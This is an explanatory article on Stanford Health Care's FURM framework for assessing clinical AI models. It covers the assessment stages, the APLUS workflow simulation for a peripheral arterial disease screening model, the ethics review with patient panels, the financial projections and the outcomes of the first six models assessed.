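# Nigam Shah and the FURM assessment of AI models in health care

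## What a FURM assessment is and how it is run

Stanford Health Care, a health system in Palo Alto, California, uses a review process called FURM (Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models) to decide whether to adopt a proposed AI model, how to deploy it and how to monitor it afterwards. Each FURM assessment covers one proposed use, which consists of a model, the patients it would be applied to and the staff who would act on its output. Many of these models use data from a patient's electronic health record to compute the probability that the patient has a disease or will soon develop one, and someone must then decide how to act on that probability.

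Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine and of biomedical data science, is the health system's first chief data scientist. In the lecture slides *Shaping the Responsible Adoption of AI in Healthcare*, he describes his job as leading the team that brings predictive algorithms into care and building a "delivery science" for judging whether AI projects are useful, reliable and fair. FURM is the main product of his work on delivery science.

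Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Standing on FURM ground*, a preprint they posted on arXiv on February 27, 2024 and revised two weeks later. *NEJM Catalyst Innovations in Care Delivery* published the article in its October 2024 issue. On its *Innovation* page, Stanford Medicine credits Shah with developing the framework, but the paper has 24 authors, with Alison Callahan first and Shah last. In *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), Stanford HAI calls Shah and Sneha Jain, who teaches cardiovascular medicine, co-creators of the framework, and names the law professor Michelle Mello and the anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher Danton Char as the creators of the ethics part.

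### Why an accurate model may help nobody

Researchers build and publish hundreds of clinical models, but hospitals routinely use very few of them. Shah calls this the "AI chasm" in another slide deck, *Creating Fair, Useful, Reliable and Models in Healthcare*. The slides don't give a number for "very few", but around the time Shah became Stanford's chief data scientist, its health system had only two algorithms guiding clinical care. One predicted which patients might die within a year, so that doctors could talk with them about their goals of care. The other predicted how long people with metastatic cancer would survive under different treatments.

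An analysis of existing guidance shaped the design of FURM. In the same interview, Shah described going through 16 or so publications on responsible medical AI, which together contained 220 recommendations. "No one is going to do 220 things every time," he said. About 12 were both widely requested and widely followed in published papers. Few of the 220 dealt with fairness, and almost none with how to tell whether a model is useful.

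Shah argues that a model's prediction is useful only if someone acts on it. A model can sort patients by risk very well without improving anyone's health. Callahan and colleagues therefore treat the effect of an AI model as the combined result of its output, the rule for acting on that output, and the staff's capacity to take the action.

Their published example concerns peripheral arterial disease (PAD), a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. Many people learn they have it only at a late stage. The proposed model estimates the probability that a patient aged 50 or over will develop PAD within a year. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, an alert prompts the patient's primary care doctor to confirm the diagnosis with an ankle-brachial index (ABI), which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. A vascular specialist then sees the patient if necessary.

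If the model flags thirty patients in a day and the ultrasound technicians have room for ten tests, a more accurate model might change which ten people get tested, but not how many. A badly chosen threshold or a doctor who has stopped reading alerts would waste some of those tests. The sample PAD report reflects this concern with capacity in its only listed next step, which is to identify providers who have the capacity to carry out the intervention.

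In his slides, Shah separates the question of whether acting has a net benefit, given its cost, from the question of how much of that benefit the hospital can get, given its staff's work capacity. He calls it "suboptimal" to build the model first, analyze its utility separately and deal with staffing limits last. FURM assessments address the question of capacity with computer simulations of the workflow.

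A hospital can add capacity by hiring more staff, but this adds to the cost of using the model, which is already high. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of over $200,000 for integrating a single model into a workflow, and give this as a reason to do the analysis before deployment. Shah raised the broader issue with a reporter in an article carried by Scientific American, asking whether AI that improves care is viable "if it increases the cost of care by 20%".

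Instead of deciding in advance, a hospital can try things and see. Shah told Stanford HAI that this can lead to "pilotitis", in which the hospital runs "pilot after pilot that goes nowhere". The word predates the current wave of hospital AI. The first reference in the FURM paper is a 2017 article by Huang, Blaschke and Lucas on "pilotitis" in digital health projects in China and Uganda. Shah also warned that a perfectly good model may help only 50 patients.

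Christopher Sharp, Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer, made a similar argument in a January 2026 webinar, which Healthcare Innovation covered in *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). He said that departments used to be able to try whatever looked interesting, but that such projects now fail because they aren't part of a larger strategy and nobody worked out the return on investment beforehand.

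### From the request to the committee

An assessment begins with a requestor, the person or team that wants to use the model. An assessment coordinator manages the process, and component leads each handle one part, such as the financial projections or the ethical review. The Data Science team also looks for problems worth solving by interviewing business and clinical leaders, running brainstorming sessions at operational meetings and shadowing employees.

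The requestors first attend a "What To Expect" session, which Callahan and colleagues compare to the survey a patient fills in before a clinic visit. The team added the session during the first six assessments to make the process more efficient and consistent. At intake, the next step, the reviewers learn how the tool works and where it would fit into the clinical routine. The ethics reviewers also begin their work at intake, according to *Our Process*, an account by HEAL-AI, the Stanford lab that carries out the ethics part of the assessment.

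The assessment has three stages. In Stage 1, the "what and why", the team defines the problem and the workflow, estimates the benefit, projects the finances and looks for ethical problems. In Stage 2, the "how", the team works out how to build or adapt the model, run it on the hospital's computers and fit it into the organization. In Stage 3, the "impact", the team plans how to test the workflow in live use and monitor it afterward.

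How much of the assessment a proposal needs depends on how far along the model is. If nobody has designed the model yet, the team starts with Stage 1 to settle what the model is for before anyone builds it. If a model already exists, the team skips much of the design work in Stage 2 and instead checks whether the model can run in production or needs reworking, which would take time and possibly money. If the model is already deployed, the remaining questions are those in Stage 3, which covers the effects that staff can observe during and after deployment.

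Shah told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, that the team also asks practical questions: who will do the work that follows from the tool's output, who will maintain the tool, and whose budget will pay for renewing the license. Stage 2 calls for named owners: a representative of the clinical service to champion the workflow, a budget owner to make the financial decisions, and an application owner for the computing side. Ideally, the first two are already involved in Stage 1.

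Each stage ends in a written report. The Stage 1 template opens with a summary of the problem, the eligible patients, the proposed model and workflow, and the limits on staff time. It then gives financial projections for the deployment year and the five years after it, the simulation results, the ethical considerations, an overall recommendation and next steps. The detailed analyses follow. Many people can contribute to a report; the PAD report, for example, names 17 authors and contributors.

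After each stage, the team goes through the report with the requestors and explains how each component affects the recommendation. The requestors can use the Stage 1 report to decide for themselves whether to continue. The report also goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, a group of leaders from Stanford Health Care and the School of Medicine, which reviews Stage 1 reports in a dedicated monthly meeting. The committee chooses which use cases should advance to Stage 2 and which should receive computing infrastructure, technical staff and money for implementation. It handles Stage 2 reports in a similar way.

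Accounts differ on how much power the committee has. Callahan and colleagues write that it "recommends" use cases, and that Technology and Digital Solutions, the health system's IT department, uses FURM assessments when it approves projects and allocates resources. According to HEAL-AI, the committee decides whether a proposed use goes forward. Becker's Hospital Review likewise reports that a governance group including members of the executive team makes the final decision. The difference may be partly in wording, since a recommendation from the people who control the budget is hard to distinguish from a decision.

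Senior executives are involved in person. Sharp said in the January 2026 webinar that they sit on the committees themselves rather than sending delegates. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that in August 2025 their team presented the pilot results for ChatEHR, a chat tool for patient records, to the executive leadership and received permission to roll it out across the organization.

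### How many assessments the team can do

In 2024 the Data Science team had enough staff to complete one assessment a month, counting each stage as a separate assessment. It wanted to see three to five projects a year through to deployment. To work out how many assessments it had to run at once, the team used Little's Law, a result from the theory of queues:

items in progress = completion rate × time per item

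The team estimated how long each component of a Stage 1 assessment takes and concluded that finishing one assessment a month meant having two under way at any given time. This implies that each assessment takes about two months. The ethics review fits within that period, as HEAL-AI designed it to take no more than 30 days.

At one assessment a month, the team can complete twelve a year. That is enough to take four proposals through all three stages if the committee rejects none, which is in the middle of the target range. Five proposals would take fifteen assessments. A proposal rejected after Stage 1 also uses up an assessment, so the upper end of the target looks out of reach for a team of that size unless some projects skip a stage or start before the last report is done. Something like this happened early on. By the time of the 2024 paper, two of the first six use cases had moved into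 implementation, but the team had completed Stages 2 and 3 for only one.

Little's Law also describes a steady state, in which work arrives about as fast as people finish it, but hospital AI does not arrive at one proposal a month. According to Shah's lecture slides, more than 30 vendor applications using AI were in production at Stanford Health Care. At that rate, Stage 1 assessments for those alone would have taken the team over two and a half years.

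### Which proposals need an assessment

*Standing on FURM ground* states that every AI system proposed for use at Stanford Health Care must have a FURM assessment, but it also describes an early case in which the team did not follow the full procedure. When asked to assess the use of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, for drafting replies to patients' messages, the team decided that it did not need to estimate usefulness or make financial projections. It carried out a "partial" assessment that covered only the ethical questions, and the project went on to a pilot.

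Shah later described a wider exemption, telling Becker's Hospital Review that AI that transcribes a Zoom meeting wouldn't need a FURM assessment and that the aim was to do the assessments "on the right things". A separate process, the Responsible AI Lifecycle (RAIL), determines when a proposal needs a FURM assessment.

Shah and colleagues date RAIL to 2023 and say it sets guidelines for sorting proposals by risk, for the FURM assessments that they require, and for monitoring after deployment. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate framework for that monitoring. Even the ethics assessment is done only "when applicable". Sharp's account from January 2026 matches that of Shah and colleagues. Every proposal goes through the same review process, whether it starts with a problem to solve or a product that someone wants to find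 a use for, and reviewers use FURM as their rubric. Stanford Health Care's page for patients lists the reviewers as academics, doctors, nurses, lawyers, computer scientists, executives and ethicists, who are advised by a council of patients and families.

Some of Stanford's public pages still give the stricter version. *Our Commitment to Using AI Safely, Responsibly, and Equitably* tells Stanford Health Care patients that its governance group assesses any new AI tool with FURM before adoption, and HEAL-AI describes the assessment as a requirement for proposed uses of AI tools. Shah's account is probably the better guide to practice, because he gives a concrete exemption and the 2026 paper describes the tiers behind it. The two versions also differ less than they seem to if "AI tool" on a page for patients means a tool that affects their care, which would exclude software for transcribing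 staff meetings. But RAIL already existed when Callahan and colleagues published the rule that every system needs an assessment, so for a time Stanford seems to have had both a universal written requirement and a separate sorting process.

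## Estimating usefulness and reviewing the ethics

The team begins Stage 1 by defining the problem, because the simulation, the financial projections and the ethical review all depend on that definition. It writes down which patients are eligible, what the model predicts and what staff will do with the prediction. It also looks for alternatives to AI and diagrams the workflow, marking each point where the model's output would lead to an action.

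In the PAD case, eligible patients are at least 50 years old, have no cancer and no earlier PAD diagnosis, and have visited a Stanford primary care clinic in the last 18 months. The sample report in *Standing on FURM ground* leaves open whether to include similar patients from the cardiovascular clinic. If a patient's risk is above the threshold, the primary care doctor gets an alert, the first step toward an ABI test and, if necessary, a visit to a specialist. The team listed two possible side effects: more heart testing after a PAD diagnosis, and alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many alerts that they stop reading them.

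Amal Ghanzouri and colleagues had already built three candidate models from the Stanford records of 3,168 patients with PAD and 16,863 without, as reported in *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool* (2022). They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The deep learning model reached 0.96, the random forest (which combines many decision trees) 0.91, and the logistic regression 0.81.

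Even the best of these models produces many false alarms. It flagged 95% of the patients with PAD and 12% of those without it. Ghanzouri and colleagues set up their test data so that 10% of patients had PAD. At that rate, in a group of 1,000 patients, the model would flag 95 of the 100 with PAD and 108 of the 900 without it. Fewer than half of the flagged patients would have the disease, which is why the workflow includes a confirming test.

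### How APLUS simulates the workflow

APLUS is an open-source Python library that Callahan, Shah and two colleagues wrote to estimate achievable utility. The user describes a workflow as a set of states, such as "Doctor Reads Alert", and gives rules for moving from one state to the next. These transitions can depend on the patient's data, chance, or whether staff have time. Each path ends in a state with a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the patient.

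APLUS's *Tutorial (PAD)* gives the settings for a doctor-driven workflow, in which the alert appears during the patient's visit:

1. About 35 patients visit each day, drawn at random from a dataset of 4,452. The model triggers an alert for anyone with a score of at least 0.5.
2. The doctor reads the alert with a set probability, which starts at 80% and which the user can vary. A doctor who reads it orders an ABI test 95% of the time.
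3. If the ABI is above 0.9, the patient gets no treatment. If it is between 0.8 and 0.9, the doctor prescribes medication. If it is lower, the doctor refers the patient to a specialist, and 80% of these patients follow up.
4. The specialist sees two patients a day on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Patients who can't get an appointment try again the next day, and give up after 30 days.
5. The specialist sends patients with an ABI below 0.45 to surgery and prescribes medication for the other PAD patients. Anyone without PAD goes untreated.

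The simulation runs for 500 days. With these settings there are about 245 visits a week and six specialist appointments, so the result depends heavily on who gets those appointments.

The utilities multiply a patient's remaining years of life, so ten years at a utility of 0.85 count as 8.5 years in full health. The team combined clinicians' opinions with estimates from a 2018 cost-effectiveness study of ABI screening by Itoga and colleagues.

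| Patient's condition | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PAD | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Moderate PAD | 0.85 | 0.90 | – |
| Severe PAD | 0.60 | – | 0.68 |

Callahan and colleagues don't calculate how sure a doctor should be before treating someone, but a threshold follows from their numbers. Medication gains 0.05 if the patient has moderate PAD (0.90 instead of 0.85) and loses 0.05 if the patient has no PAD (0.95 instead of 1). If *p* is the probability of moderate PAD, the expected gain is:

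0.05 × *p* − 0.05 × (1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above 50%. For surgery, which gains 0.08 in severe PAD and loses 0.30 in a healthy person, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 79%. Only about 47% of the patients flagged in the example above would have PAD, so prescribing medication to all of them without an ABI test would do slightly more harm than good if the disease was moderate.

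In the tutorial's code, a PAD patient with an ABI between 0.45 and 0.55 has a utility of 0.60 if untreated and 0.90 on medication, on the assumption that early medication prevents the need for surgery later. That gain of 0.30 is six times the gain in moderate PAD. Much of the simulated benefit therefore depends on finding a fairly small group of patients in time.

### What limits the benefit

To see how much benefit is lost to limits on staff, the team compared each workflow with two extremes. In "Treat None", every patient gets a score of 0 and nobody is flagged. In the "Optimistic" scenario, staff have unlimited capacity. The relative achieved utility is:

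(utility of the workflow − utility of Treat None) ÷ (utility of Optimistic − utility of Treat None)

If Treat None averaged 0.96 per patient, the Optimistic scenario 0.98 and the real workflow 0.97, the relative achieved utility would be 50%. The measure is the share of the possible benefit that patients receive, so a high percentage can still mean a small improvement in health if the possible benefit is small. The team also ran a "Treat All" baseline, in which every patient gets a score of 1, to check whether the model was better than flagging everyone.

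The team also simulated a nurse-driven workflow, in which a central group of nurses reviews each day's predictions, follows up with as many patients as it can, and refers patients directly to the specialist. The nurses either take the patients with the highest scores ("ranked screening") or choose at random among those above a threshold. With a specialist who saw two patients a day, the benefit stopped growing once the nurses could follow up with about three patients a day, because extra nurses would only have referred more patients to a specialist who was already fully booked.

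The models differed less in usefulness than their AUCs suggest. The deep learning model did best when nurses chose at random among patients who scored above a threshold, but its advantage was negligible once nurses could handle more than three patients a day. Under ranked screening, the three models achieved about the same utility at every level of nurse capacity. The team specified the random forest in its Stage 2 report without explaining why, even though it rated the deep learning model highest in its Stage 1 report. If nurses use ranked screening, patients should lose little benefit from that choice.

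In the doctor-driven workflow, the deep learning model did better than Treat All only when doctors read more than 40% of alerts. When they read few alerts, few patients reach the specialist, so the model's accuracy matters less. As doctors read more, referrals exceed the specialist's two appointments a day, and a more accurate model keeps those appointments for people likely to have PAD.

A 40% reading rate may be hard to reach, since the APLUS tutorial cites earlier studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. But the comparison is biased against the model, because the simulated doctors are just as likely to read an alert when every patient triggers one. Real doctors would probably soon ignore a system that flagged all 35 of the day's patients.

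Finally, the team compared the two workflows, this time with a specialist who could see five patients a day. The nurse-driven workflow was better when nurses had plenty of capacity, and the doctor-driven workflow was better when doctors read most of their alerts. If doctors ignored most alerts, even a small nursing team did better. The team later planned its trial of the PAD model around a list of patients for nurses to contact.

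### How far to trust the simulation

Several of the assumptions favor one workflow over the other. The simulated nurses never ignore a prediction, although Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that real nurses might get alert fatigue too, so the nurse-driven workflow may look better than it is. The doctor-driven workflow benefits because its doctors can order any number of ABI tests. The Stage 1 report lists the ultrasound technicians' daily capacity as a constraint, but the tutorial's code for this workflow includes no such limit.

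The simulated doctors also ignore alerts at random, while real doctors have reasons for ignoring them. Ghanzouri and colleagues showed a dashboard with the model's score to 12 physicians, half of them in primary care. Nine thought it could improve the diagnosis of PAD, but six found the score hard to interpret and four described PAD as a low priority in primary care. One asked whether a patient with limited time should have a PAD screen or a colonoscopy. The simulation underestimates the benefit if doctors mostly skip alerts for patients who have little to gain, but overestimates it if they skip them in busy visits with very sick patients.

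The most generous assumption Callahan and colleagues make is that the specialist always chooses the best treatment. In the tutorial's code, the specialist knows who has PAD, so no healthy person in the doctor-driven workflow ever has surgery, and the utility of 0.70 for that outcome has no effect on the results. A false alarm can still take up an appointment or lead a primary care doctor to prescribe unnecessary medication.

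Another problem is that the simulation relies on recorded diagnoses to determine who has PAD, but doctors often miss the disease, which is why the workflow exists. Ghanzouri and colleagues cite a screening study of older and higher-risk patients in which 55% of those with PAD had no diagnosis. Some of the "healthy" patients in the dataset therefore probably had undiagnosed PAD. The simulation would count treating them as a mistake, even though they are the patients the model is supposed to help.

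These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but the finding about the specialist's capacity doesn't depend much on them. An earlier simulation by Shah's team shows how such a finding can affect a staffing decision. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), Shah described a study of Stanford's model that predicts which patients might die within a year. A conversation about future care with the right patient saved about $8,400, and one with the wrong patient cost about $3,300. The team simulated 500 hospital days and found that following up with half of the patients after discharge would deliver 75% of the possible benefit. Without the study, Shah said, the hospital might have expanded its inpatient staff instead, which was less cost-effective.

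*Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* describes plans to use APLUS for another disease, a connective tissue disorder. The goal is to estimate the model's value before committing money and staff to deploying it.

### The ethical review

A simulation can estimate how many patients benefit, but not whether patients and staff would accept the way the hospital uses the model. Reviewers look for value mismatches by interviewing developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff. The interviews cover seven principles, for which the paper cites several sources, including the US Defense Innovation Board's 2019 AI principles for the military.

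| Principle | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for the model's performance once it is in use? |
| Equity | Might the model work better for some groups of patients than for others? |
| Traceability | Can people inspect and audit the model's methods? |
| Reliability | Has anyone tested the model's safety in a similar setting? |
| Governance | Can staff detect harm and turn the model off? |
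| Nonmaleficence | What evidence is there that the model would improve patients' health? |
| Autonomy | What should the hospital tell patients about the model, if anything? |

The design team for the PAD model wanted to reduce missed diagnoses among patients who are not white men, but the equity review noted that early data suggested most of the patients screened would be white. About 70% of the patients in Ghanzouri and colleagues' data were white too. The reviewers told the team to calculate whether the other groups would be large enough to reveal benefits or harms.

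Under reliability, the reviewers wrote that nobody had tested the model's safety or defined what a safety test would involve. They also warned of "self-fulfilling prophecies", in which clinicians change a patient's care because of an unvalidated prediction. Other concerns were that an automated suggestion might carry more authority than it deserves, that people might use the score for unintended purposes once it was in a patient's chart, and that a PAD prediction might lead to more heart procedures, which have their own complications. It was unclear who would track the model's use or who would be liable if a patient came to harm. The overall recommendation was still to proceed.

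The reviewers interviewed only the people leading the model's design. They acknowledged this limitation and said they had not assessed any value mismatch apart from unintended uses of the prediction. They therefore raised sensible questions but did little of what the method is mainly meant to do, since people who designed a model can't say where patients disagree with them.

Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether a model is less accurate for some patients. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, tested this directly for two models at Stanford that predict death within a year. They compared the predictions with doctors' answers when asked whether they would be surprised if a patient died in the next year or two. Both models missed a larger share of the high-risk patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose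 race was listed as "Other". The audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, far longer than is available for an ethical review within a two-month assessment.

Equal accuracy alone does not make the use of a model fair. Shah told Stanford HAI that researchers spend too much time on whether a model is equally accurate for everyone and too little on whether the intervention benefits everyone equally. He gave the example of a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment. A clinic could respond by double-booking the slot or by offering the patient a ride, with very different effects on people who have trouble getting there.

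Sometimes the team carries out only the ethical review in Stage 1, as it did for a project that used GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. Callahan and colleagues present this as a sign that the process may need adjusting for other kinds of AI, but don't explain why the project needed no estimate of usefulness. One likely reason is that a draft reply doesn't put patients in a queue for a specialist, so APLUS would have had less to simulate. But clinicians still have to read and correct the drafts, and their usefulness also depends on whether this saves clinicians time.

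### How HEAL-AI involves patients

Michelle Mello and Danton Char now run the ethical reviews through their lab, HEAL-AI, which interviews a wider range of people than the PAD reviewers did. For each tool, the lab speaks with eight to ten people: proposers of the tool, its intended users, and current or former patients. The number is a compromise between hearing enough views and finishing within the 30-day limit. The lab gives the proposers direct feedback so they can improve their plans, but says it also sometimes helps the hospital turn a tool down.

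The biggest change is a standing group of patients. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, ten volunteers joined in fall 2024, some with long careers in computer science and others new to AI. The lab trains them in the basics and pays them for their time. Before a review, a four-person focus group receives a plain-English description of the tool, including why its proposers want it and what is known about its performance. The group then discusses the tool over Zoom with a moderator.

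The lab asks the patients about choices that developers might otherwise make for them, such as whether the hospital should seek consent and whether a predictive tool should err toward false alarms or missed cases. For the PAD model, the choice between false alarms and missed cases would help set the alert threshold. The ethics team looks for common themes in the transcripts and drafts a report. All panel members can suggest changes, and a separate group of AI ethics experts checks whether the team has missed any issues and whether its recommendations are strong enough.

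The panel has since grown. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports that the lab has recruited 14 patients and holds focus groups monthly, though the lab's own page says they meet every couple of months. Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* reports that the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which funds research comparing treatments and ways of delivering care, awarded the lab $1 million to expand.

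The published accounts of the process are favorable, but they come from people involved in it. In *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026), the lab's two directors and two patients from the panel conclude that involving patients is "feasible and valuable". They write that after a year, patients were giving useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments", and that people with long experience of care at the hospital can point out problems in its workflows. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* mentions alert fatigue, missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws as subjects on which patients have influenced decisions.

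Char and colleagues describe the method in more detail and report the ethical issues they found in two tools based on large language models. One drafts nurses' end-of-shift notes, and the other writes clinical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. HEAL-AI's *Resources* page also has the lab's sample reports on a radiology reporting tool, a tool that writes notes on clinic visits, and one that drafts appeals against insurance denials. These accounts are good evidence that a small team can do the reviews and that patients can contribute to them. To find out whether the reviews prevent harm, someone would have to follow the tools after deployment and check which predicted problems occurred and which problems the reviewers missed.

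## Financial projections and the decisions on six models

Stage 1 also includes a financial projection, which estimates how much the hospital would earn and spend by using the model. The data science team prepares it with Stanford Health Care's finance department.

### How the team projects costs and revenue

A projection covers only the difference from current practice. If doctors already ordered 500 ABI tests a year and would order 800 with the model, the team would count the extra 300. The costs include building or buying the model, maintaining it, paying the staff who act on its output, and providing the care that follows. That care also brings in revenue.

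Once the team has figures for the deployment year and the next five years, it checks how much a 10% increase in each input would change the profit by the fifth year. This shows which assumptions the team most needs to get right.

For PAD, the team assumed that the flag rate (the share of screened patients the model flags) and the positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) would stay constant. It expected the primary care clinics to grow and to retain about 76% of their patients. It also counted the heart procedures that would follow from new PAD diagnoses.

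The projected profit depended most on patient retention, the flag rate and the positive predictive value. Inflation, operating costs, the size of the eligible population and the salaries of vascular technicians and specialists made the least difference. The specialist's limited time was the bottleneck in the simulation. If salaries hardly affect the profit, the hospital can probably afford more specialist appointments, though the team warned against hiring more staff than the workflow needs.

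Oddly, the sample report in *Standing on FURM ground* projects that a 10% increase in retention would lower the profit, while increases in the other two inputs would raise it. The team doesn't explain why. Perhaps most of the money comes from new diagnoses, and a clinic that keeps its patients has fewer new people to screen. That would fit the high profit the team expected in the deployment year, when the model would screen everyone for the first time. The result could also be a mistake in the table, since the report is inconsistent elsewhere. Its summary says the eligible population will shrink, but the detailed projection assumes it will grow.

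### Profit from false alarms

The hospital expected to lose money on vascular surgery, which treats PAD itself. Much of the revenue would come from newly diagnosed patients who went on to have cardiovascular surgery. A large share of the profit margin would come from ABI tests on patients who turned out not to have PAD. The team warned that this "may incur scrutiny from payors", the insurers and public programs that pay for the tests.

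Any screening program tests many healthy people, and the ABI is a noninvasive test. In the example in the previous section, just over half of the flagged patients didn't have PAD, so a large number of negative tests wouldn't be a sign of abuse. The problem is that the hospital has a financial incentive when it sets the alert threshold. A lower threshold would raise the profit by flagging more patients, but reduce it because a smaller share of them would have PAD. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, or whether the most profitable threshold is also a good one for patients.

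The ethics reviewers listed additional heart procedures as a possible harm, while the financial projection counts them as revenue. Both can be right, since some people with PAD also have heart disease that needs treatment. But a hospital that earns money from these procedures has reason to be careful about judging for itself whether they were necessary.

Stanford removed the dollar figures and nearly all the percentages from the published report, so nobody outside can check the projection. Readers can see that the team expected a profit, but not how large. The team called the projection preliminary and planned to update it after a pilot study.

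### The six verdicts

Callahan and colleagues summarize the first six Stage 1 assessments. "Independently sustainable" means that the team expected the project to cover its own costs.

| Model | Patients affected per year | Financial result | Main ethical concern | Outcome by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for PAD | ~1,400 | Independently sustainable | Most patients screened may be white, though the project aims to reduce missed cases in other groups | Advanced to implementation |
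| Coronary calcium on CT scans | ~5,800 | Independently sustainable | Unclear who would manage the use of the scores | Did not advance; no reason given |
| Emergency visits by oncology patients | ~700 | Needs external support | May favor patients who are more likely to seek care | Did not advance: nursing costs too high for the number of patients |
| Heart-attack screening in the emergency department | ~150 | Needs external support | Other patients might have less access to heart tracings (ECGs) | Did not advance: too few patients for the cost |
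| Inpatient documentation and coding | ~35,000 | Independently sustainable | Higher billing could raise patients' own costs | Advanced to implementation |
| Hospital-acquired sepsis | ~2,700 | Needs external support | No testing in a clinical setting | Did not advance: costs of missed cases too high relative to the benefits |

Some costs are the same however many patients a model affects, so the number of patients matters. The integration cost of over $200,000 that the paper cites comes from a 2017 article by Sendak, Balu and Schulman, so it may be out of date. Spread over a year's patients, $200,000 would be about $1,300 per patient for the heart-attack model, $140 for PAD and less than $6 for documentation. These figures exclude the costs of staff and care.

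The main expense in the oncology project was staff. The requestors wanted to hire full-time nurses to contact patients at risk of an unplanned emergency visit, but only patients with breast cancer, lung cancer or lymphoma would have been eligible, a small proportion of those Stanford treats for cancer. Callahan and colleagues write that including other cancers could change the result.

The reason given for sepsis is harder to follow. The team compared the benefit of the cases the model would catch with the cost of those it would miss, such as longer hospital stays. But a projection should measure the difference from current practice, and many of the patients the model missed would have had long stays anyway. The comparison makes more sense if the team expected staff to rely on the model and become less alert to sepsis, but the paper doesn't say so.

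### What makes a project "worthy"

Callahan and colleagues describe an "emerging pattern" in what the committee considers a "worthy project", but they don't give separate reasons for advancing the PAD and documentation models. A worthy project should benefit many patients and be financially sustainable, though it doesn't have to make a profit. The hospital should also be able to monitor the ethical problems or fix them by changing the workflow.

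Of these conditions, the financial one fits the decisions best. The three models that needed external support did not advance, and two of the three sustainable ones did. According to the paper, a project can advance without covering its own costs if the hospital budgets for the difference, but none of the first six advanced this way.

The number of patients explains the decisions less well. The sepsis model would have affected nearly twice as many patients as the PAD model, and the calcium model about four times as many. The table counts patients "impacted", not all of whom would necessarily benefit. For example, the documentation tool has the highest count, at 35,000, but its effect on some of those patients might be a higher bill.

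Ethical concerns don't seem to have decided any of the cases. The reviewers made almost the same criticism of the sepsis and PAD models, that nobody had worked out what safety testing would involve, but PAD still advanced. The calcium model seems to meet all three conditions, unless the committee saw a problem that the paper leaves out. The team described the "worthy project" after seeing the decisions, and there were only six, so it is better treated as a summary of those decisions than as a rule for future ones.

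The pattern does put a model at a disadvantage if it helps a few patients a great deal. A model that helps only 50 patients, as in Shah's warning, could still be very valuable if it saved their lives rather than slightly shortening their waits. The utilities from the PAD simulation allow a rough comparison. If 700 of the 1,400 PAD patients had moderate disease and all of them started medication, for a gain of 0.05 each, the heart-attack model's 150 patients would need to gain an average of 0.23 each to match that total benefit, which is a large gain. If only 140 of the PAD patients were treated, an average gain of less than 0.05 would be enough.

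The committee may not have been able to make this comparison. For heart-attack screening, the team would measure utility by how long patients wait in the emergency department, while for PAD it used quality-adjusted life years. The paper includes a full report only for PAD, so readers can't compare the expected health benefits of the six models either. A common measure of benefit per patient would make it easier to argue for outside funding of a small but valuable project.

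### What happened to the models after 2024

According to Tsering (2025), in *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, the PAD model went live on May 15, 2025, about 15 months after the preprint appeared. The workflow had changed by then. Patients the model flags now answer questions about their symptoms, online or when staff take them to the exam room. The primary care doctor gets a notification only if the patient has symptoms, and can then refer the patient to the vascular clinic for an ABI test.

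Asking about symptoms should mean fewer alerts and fewer tests on healthy people. That should also reduce the profit from false alarms, so the original financial projection is probably no longer accurate. But the workflow will miss people who have PAD without noticeable symptoms. Tsering's article appeared three weeks after the launch and gives no results for patients.

Two registered trials of PAD screening tools could provide better evidence, although it is unclear whether either tests this workflow. UC San Diego is sponsoring one, led by Elsie Ross, whose work was the basis for Stanford's model. UC San Diego expects to enroll 7,800 participants and will measure the rate of new PAD diagnoses. Stanford is due to join as a validation site after the first 52 weeks, but the trial was not yet accepting patients in March 2026. A smaller Stanford trial, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Evaluation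 of an Electronic Health Record-based Screening Tool for Peripheral Artery Disease*, would compare testing, diagnosis and treatment over six months. It had not begun enrolling in February 2026.

Stanford researchers have done much more to test AI that finds coronary calcium, a sign of heart artery disease, on CT scans taken for other reasons. Their trials may not have used the exact model assessed with FURM, but they test the same idea, that finding calcium can lead doctors to prescribe statins. *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium* (Sandhu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier trial that looked for calcium on old chest scans. After notification of the finding, 51.2% of patients were prescribed a statin, compared with 6.9% under usual care.

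A second trial began on January 8, 2024, seven weeks before the FURM preprint appeared. BiotechHunter's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial* lists 202 participants. In the notification group, the patient's cardiologist, or primary care doctor if there was no cardiologist, got a message with images of the calcium. The patient got a message too. This is one answer to the FURM reviewers' question about who would manage the use of the scores. The timing also suggests that the calcium model may not have advanced with the other two because the hospital was waiting for the trial.

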